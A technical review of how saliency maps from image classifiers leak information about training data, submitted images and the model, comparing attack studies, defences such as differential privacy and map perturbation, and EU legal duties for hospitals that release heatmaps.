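A saliency map that doesn't depend on the network, like the output of an edge detector, reveals nothing about the network's weights or training images. It can still reveal the image it was computed from, which puts the person in the photograph at risk. Someone attempting membership inference already has that image, so the map gives them no new information. A map must depend on the network to some degree to be faithful, and also to leak information about training, but faithfulness and leakage don't necessarily increase together.

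### The DeepLeak ranking

Ben Hmida and colleagues measured membership leakage for a wider range of methods. The table gives the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate for six of these methods. Like guided backpropagation, deconvolution discards negative gradients during the backward pass, but it ignores which ReLUs the image activated.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
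|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 16.1% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.9% | 45.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient times input | 2.4% | 24.7% | 46.4% |
| Plain gradients | 5.2% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 6.8% | 0.4% or 0.7% |
| Occlusion | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-100, guided backpropagation leaked almost seven times as much as Grad-CAM, although it fails the randomisation tests and Grad-CAM passes them. Occlusion leaked least, even though it directly measures how the prediction changes when part of the image is covered. Both results contradict the claim that more faithful maps leak more.

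The figures may not measure membership, however, since the attack could have learned to recognise which collection a picture came from. Maps that copy the picture would also make its collection easier to recognise, so the figures for guided backpropagation and deconvolution might be high because their maps retain much of the picture.

The ranking is also unstable. On traffic signs, gradient times input leaked far more than guided backpropagation. With a DenseNet-161 as the shadow model on CIFAR-10, guided backpropagation and deconvolution fell to 0%, while plain gradients rose to 7.1%.

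Ben Hmida and colleagues did not compare leakage with faithfulness. They considered a standard measure of faithfulness called infidelity, but its values ranged from 10 to 100 for some methods and from 1,000 to 40,000 for others. They instead measured how much a map changes when the picture changes slightly. A stable map can still be a wrong explanation, as an edge detector's output is.

### What the attacker needs from the map

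In their survey, Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a saliency map increases the privacy risk when it preserves the quantity an attack needs. They reject any general rule that richer or more faithful explanations leak more.

For example, both maps of the three-pixel model describe it correctly, but the gradient map reveals the model and the contribution map can reveal the picture.

Removal tests provide another example, because they use only the order of the pixels. Replacing every score in a map with its rank does not change the map's result on ROAD. But every map of the same size then has the same total, so the attack by Huang and colleagues, which compares totals, would get no information from it. The attack by Liu and colleagues would probably work almost as well, because it uses the map mainly to decide which pixels to remove first. Two maps with the same faithfulness score can therefore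 leak different amounts, depending on the attack.

The same is true of attacks that copy a classifier. SmoothGrad maps were a poor substitute for raw gradients in the MEGEX attack on CIFAR-10, but not in the attack by Milli and colleagues. SmoothGrad also ranked first on the ROAD faithfulness test in the membership study, so doing well on that test did not make it a good tool for every attack.

The evidence against a general rule is strong, since a few clear counterexamples are enough. The survey's explanation has weaker support, because it is easy to say after an attack succeeds that the map must have preserved what the attack needed. To test this explanation, researchers would have to specify in advance what the attack needs, remove it from the map, and check that the attack fails. Most of the 25 studies in the survey were not designed to do this, and they differ in their networks, data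 and measures of success.

A limited version of the trade-off is still plausible. An attack that uses a map to find the regions that matter to the network should work better when the map identifies those regions more accurately. This would explain the results of Liu and colleagues without implying that more faithful maps also make it easier to reconstruct faces or copy networks.

### An experiment that would settle the question

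Comparing different saliency methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods also differ in resolution and in how precisely they report their scores. Ben Hmida and colleagues found, for example, that SHAP maps with fewer segments leaked less. Oksuz and colleagues call for experiments in which only the explanation changes. To test the trade-off, those explanations should also differ only in faithfulness.

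A researcher could start with a network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, because HiResCAM's map is known to be correct for such a network, apart from a constant. The researcher could then make the map gradually less faithful by moving some of the gradients to the wrong positions before multiplying them by the activations.

In the earlier example with activations [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and gradients [[2, 0], [0, −1]], the correct map is [[8, 0], [0, −4]]. Swapping the two nonzero gradients gives [[−4, 0], [0, 8]]. The new map has the same numbers on the same grid, but the positive value is in the wrong corner.

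A larger network would need several controls.

- Every version of the map should have the same grid, the same scale and the same number of possible values.
- The gradients should move in the same way for every picture. A new random arrangement each time would add noise, which could reduce leakage by itself.
- The attacker should train again for each version, since an attack trained on correct maps might fail on the others merely because they look unfamiliar.
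- The researcher should measure faithfulness by the distance from the correct map. ROAD would be a poor choice for testing an attack that uses the same removal procedure.

The researcher would also need to run each attack without a map to calculate the marginal leakage. If faithfulness itself causes leakage, the marginal leakage should fall as more gradients move, whichever attack is used. If Oksuz and colleagues are right, the results should depend on the attack. Membership inference by removing pixels should become less effective, because the map would no longer identify the regions that matter. Face reconstruction should lose much less effectiveness, because even the least faithful map would still contain the activations that the face produced.

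## How can leakage be reduced, and at what cost?

A measure that protects the training images may not protect the images that people submit or the classifier itself. The strongest protection for training images changes how the network learns. Less demanding measures alter the predictions or maps that a service returns, or restrict who can obtain them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one image, M a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of possible trained networks. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

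Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. Suppose ε is 1 and training without a certain patient's scan has a 1% chance of producing a network in S. With the scan, the chance is at most 2.7% plus δ.

The same formula limits membership inference. Let S be the set of networks that would lead an attacker to conclude that a particular scan was in the training set. If she concludes this 0.1% of the time when the scan was not in the training set, she can conclude it at most e^ε · 0.1% + δ of the time when it was. For any attack, this limit is about 0.27% when ε = 1 and 0.74% when ε = 2. When ε = 8, the limit is above 100%, so the formula rules out almost nothing at this false positive rate.

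The guarantee applies to one record. If a patient contributed five scans and each counts as a separate record, the patient's budget is five times as large, and δ grows too.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Ordinary training takes a small batch of images and computes, for each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It then averages these gradients and uses the result to adjust the weights. (These are not the gradients that saliency maps use.) An unusual scan can have a very large gradient and so leave a strong trace in the weights. Huang and colleagues describe the standard private training method, DP-SGD, which adds two steps to this process.

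1. Shorten any gradient g that is longer than a limit C, by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length.
2. Add up the shortened gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to each weight's total, and divide by the number of images.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. In a batch of 500, no image can move the average by more than 1/500, or 0.002. If σ is 1, the noise in each weight's average also has a standard deviation of 0.002, which hides the contribution of any one image. Each training step uses part of the privacy budget, and an accounting method adds up the total.

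A saliency map computed from only the private network and the submitted image has the same differential privacy guarantee for the training images as the network. Anyone with the network could compute the map, so the map reveals no more about the training set than the network does. This property of differential privacy is called immunity to post-processing, and it holds for any number of maps and any saliency method that uses no other private data. Some methods do use other data, such as the many baseline images that Expected Gradients averages over. If these are patients' scans, they need their own protection. Oksuz and colleagues make this distinction for reference data in general. Grad-CAM needs no reference images.

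Private training doesn't protect the submitted image, which isn't a training record. A similar guarantee for submissions would require the maps of any two scans that count as neighbours to be almost indistinguishable. If every pair of scans counted as neighbours, the map could hardly show a radiologist anything about the scan in front of her. Oksuz and colleagues list a suitable definition of "neighbours" for submitted images as an open problem. Private training also isn't designed to stop anyone from copying the classifier.

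### What private training costs

Liu and colleagues applied DP-SGD to their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and repeated their membership attack with Grad-CAM. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 5.0% of the members without DP-SGD and 0.2% with a privacy budget of 200,000, but that budget lowered the network's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With budgets of 1,000 and 100, the attack did no better than guessing, and accuracy fell by 28.8 and 34.7 points. The original network classified only about 45% of new pictures correctly, so the network trained with a budget of 100 was close to useless.

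A privacy budget of 200,000 guarantees practically nothing, since e^200,000 is astronomically large. The attack failed because the clipping and noise happened to disrupt it, and a better attack might succeed. The maps also got worse. When Liu and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge filter on the ROAD removal test, the edge filter did better whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. At this budget, the hospital would lose accuracy and useful heatmaps and get practically no guarantee of privacy.

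Huang and colleagues got much better results with privacy budgets small enough to give a meaningful guarantee. They started with vision transformers that others had already trained on public photographs, and used private training only to adapt them. The table shows accuracy on new pictures and the share of training-set members that their attack identified from plain gradient maps at a 0.1% false positive rate.

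| Privacy budget | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 96.1% | 9.0% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 0.42% | 84.3% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.21% | 80.9% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 0.16% | 77.3% | 0.13% |

Private training with a privacy budget of 8 improved accuracy on new pictures. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network was overfitted, with 98.7% accuracy on its training pictures, and the noise added in private training reduced this to 86.9%. Some of the drop in leakage may therefore come from less overfitting, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training earlier. Huang and colleagues found that their attack worked better the longer they trained a network. Stopping early has little downside, but it provides no formal guarantee of privacy.

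The starting point probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A network that already recognises shapes and textures has less to learn from the private images, so noise does less damage. But the guarantee covers only the images used to adapt the network, and the benefit may be smaller when those images look unlike the public ones. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 84.1% with a budget of 1. Medical scans differ from ImageNet photographs at least as much as house numbers do, so a hospital shouldn't expect to match the CIFAR-10 result. Huang and colleagues also didn't test Grad-CAM or check whether the maps remained faithful, which they consider necessary before anyone uses private training where explanations matter.

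Ben Hmida and colleagues also ran their attack on privately trained networks, with privacy budgets of 8 to 10. With Grad-CAM, it found between 0.18% and 0.30% of the members. With LIME on traffic signs, it still found 18.5%, compared with 21.5% without private training. A budget of 9 allows this in theory, but the result is odd because Huang and colleagues' attack almost completely failed at 8. An attack that recognised which collection a picture came from, rather than whether the network had trained on it, would still work after private training, as this one did.

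### Disguising the probabilities

MemGuard changes the probabilities a network returns, but not the network itself. For each query, it adds a small disturbance chosen to mislead a second network trained to recognise members of the training set from these probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with a distortion budget of 1.0, which is large enough to let a service report 55% and 45% for two classes when the network's real output was 95% and 5%. That is a serious drawback if a doctor uses the probability.

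With MemGuard in place, the attack with Grad-CAM found 2.4% of the members instead of 5.0%. The shares found with SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME also fell by about half. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage to the maps, which MemGuard leaves exposed. This is plausible, but they didn't test their attack without a map against MemGuard. On the undefended network, that version found 3.9% of the members, so much of the remaining 2.4% could come from the repeated queries.

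### Altering the maps

Ben Hmida and colleagues tried to reduce leakage from the maps themselves. For methods without adjustable settings, such as plain gradients, they clip extreme scores, set scores below a threshold to zero, and then add random noise. With the gradients 5, 2 and −1 from the three-pixel model, clipping at 3 gives 3, 2 and −1, and a threshold of 1 then gives 3, 2 and 0. With noise added, the released map might be 2.8, 2.3 and −0.1. A search program tries about 20 combinations of clipping limits, thresholds and noise levels to find one that gives a stable map with low leakage.

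For Grad-CAM, the program instead varies how the software enlarges the coarse grid and whether it takes the feature maps at a layer's input or output. The table gives the share of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Method | Change | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Different settings | 0.95% | 0.00% | 6.78% | 0.26% |
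| Grad-CAM++ | Different settings | 6.70% | 1.44% | 18.00% | 3.60% |
| Plain gradients | Clipping, threshold, noise | 5.24% | 0.06% | 18.84% | 0.00% |
| Guided backpropagation | Clipping, threshold, noise | 10.94% | 1.34% | 45.32% | 0.48% |

These reductions are large and don't require retraining the classifier. But some of the figures are below the 0.1% expected from guessing, which suggests that the search picked settings on which this particular attack happened to fail. The published procedure applies a given attack network to the altered maps and doesn't include retraining it on them, whereas a real attacker would train a network on maps like those the service releases.

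She could also undo some of the changes. Common methods of enlarging a Grad-CAM grid apply a fixed calculation to its few numbers, so she can usually recover the grid if she knows the method. If the service adds fresh noise each time, she can request the same map 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to a tenth. Reusing the same noise for the same picture prevents this, unless she submits slightly different copies. Ben Hmida and colleagues state that their defences are empirical and offer no formal guarantee.

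The reported average loss of "utility" is at most 3.3%, but utility here means the map's stability when the picture changes slightly. A blank heatmap never changes, so it would have perfect utility and no leakage. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise alone to plain gradient maps improved the measure by 88%, although noise can't make a map describe the network better. The loss of faithfulness from these defences is therefore unknown, and measuring it would take a randomisation or removal test on the altered maps.

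Success against membership inference does not carry over to other attacks. Simple perturbations of the maps hardly affected an attempt to copy a classifier. To counter the reconstruction of faces, Jeong and colleagues proposed training one network to add noise while another learns to reconstruct the picture despite it. This defence is better matched to the threat, but a stronger reconstruction network could still weaken the protection.

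### Five ways to obtain an explanation

All these measures depend on the attacker asking the service for a map. Oksuz and colleagues identify five ways she could get one, and argue that no single defence covers them all.

| How the attacker obtains the explanation | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it for her own query | Fewer and coarser maps, altered scores, query limits for each verified user | Protecting only the probabilities |
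| She derives it from predictions or from her own copy of the classifier | Less detailed predictions, obstacles to copying | Switching the maps off |
| She steals, intercepts or is sent another person's map | Access rules, encryption, early deletion, access logs | Query limits, private training |
| She has inside access to the network or its training | Restricted permissions for staff and auditors | Controls on the public service |
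| The owner publishes a simplified model that explains the whole classifier | A privacy test before publication | Any control on later queries |

Private training applies to several categories in this table. It limits what anyone, including an insider or someone who downloads a published explanation computed from the finished network, can learn from that network about a training image. It can't stop an insider from opening the training images.

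Query limits can fail because, as Oksuz and colleagues note, an attacker can spread her queries over many accounts, and some attacks need so few queries that they resemble normal use. A simpler option for a hospital is to have its classifier accept only scans that come directly from its own scanners. An outsider then can't submit the altered copies of a picture that Liu and colleagues' attack requires.

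Releasing a simplified model (the last row of the table) needs the most caution, because the owner can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which such a model leaked more about training set membership than the classifier it explained.

### The right to an explanation in European law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that make automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for them. The duty applies mainly to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It may not apply when a radiologist makes her own diagnosis and uses the classifier as a second opinion.

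In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a list of every computing step would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests.

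The ruling concerned credit scores and doesn't require a heatmap, but its reasoning fits poorly with releasing only a heatmap. A map that highlights regions the network did not use doesn't describe the procedure "actually" applied, however convincing it looks. The court's suggestion about different data is closer to a removal test, in which the hospital might report that covering a certain region changed the prediction from "malignant" to "benign". The ruling also means that the fear that someone will copy the classifier doesn't by itself justify refusing an explanation.

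Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person subject to a seriously harmful decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The right excludes critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Annex III includes systems that prioritise emergency patients and systems that recognise emotions. Many diagnostic classifiers count as high-risk because they are medical devices, but that alone doesn't bring them under Article 86.

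The original Act made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, with August 2028 as the other new date. European Parliament Research, in its briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and mainly bought time. The right in Article 86 is separate from the postponed duties but refers to the same list of systems, so a hospital that wants to rely on the later date should first check in the amending regulation that the date applies to this right.

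### When a stored heatmap is personal data

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A heatmap filed under a patient's name or record number clearly qualifies. Because it relates to a diagnosis, it is normally also health data, which is subject to stricter conditions under Article 9. Replacing the name with a code doesn't change this for a hospital that keeps the key.

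It is less clear whether a heatmap without a name or code is personal data. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. An overlay that shows the patient's face would usually meet this test, but a bare grid of 49 numbers from a chest X-ray probably wouldn't, unless someone could match it to a named scan by computing the map again. The reconstruction results show that even a bare map computed from a photo of a face can help to identify someone, and better image generators could make people identifiable from maps that a hospital stored years ago.

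If a stored heatmap is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to keep it, must protect it, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. The patient can also ask for a copy. The simplest way to reduce these duties is not to store the map. Grad-CAM produces essentially the same map from the same scan, network and settings, so a hospital that must keep the scan anyway can record the settings and recompute the map when someone needs it.

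### What a hospital could release

The hospital could give patients a short written explanation with the predicted condition, how much weight the radiologist gave to the classifier, and a description of any test done by covering part of the scan. If the hospital adds a heatmap, one coarse overlay for the predicted class is enough. The patient is normally entitled to the scan, so the overlay reveals little more to her, but the hospital should send it through the same secure channel as the scan and warn her that sharing the overlay also shares the scan. The hospital does not need to release raw scores, maps for other classes, or a web service that explains uploaded pictures, since these mainly give an attacker more to use.

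Clinicians could see a more detailed map next to the scan, in the system where they already view it. They have access to the patient's images and diagnosis, so privacy is a weak reason to blur the map or add noise, which could mislead them. The useful controls are a personal login, a record of who opened which map, and no export by default. The map should show negative values in a second colour so a radiologist can see what counted against the prediction, and its label should name the exact method and layer.

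Auditors need more than heatmaps, because whoever supplies the classifier can manipulate it to produce misleading ones. They should be able to run the network on their own images, randomise its weights, cover parts of an image and inspect the raw gradients. Because this access would also help an attacker most, a hospital could provide it on a computer it controls, use scans only from patients who have agreed to this use, and release only summary results. The auditors could also run membership and reconstruction attacks on the hospital's own classifier, with and without the saliency maps, after retraining the attacks on the maps the hospital plans to release.
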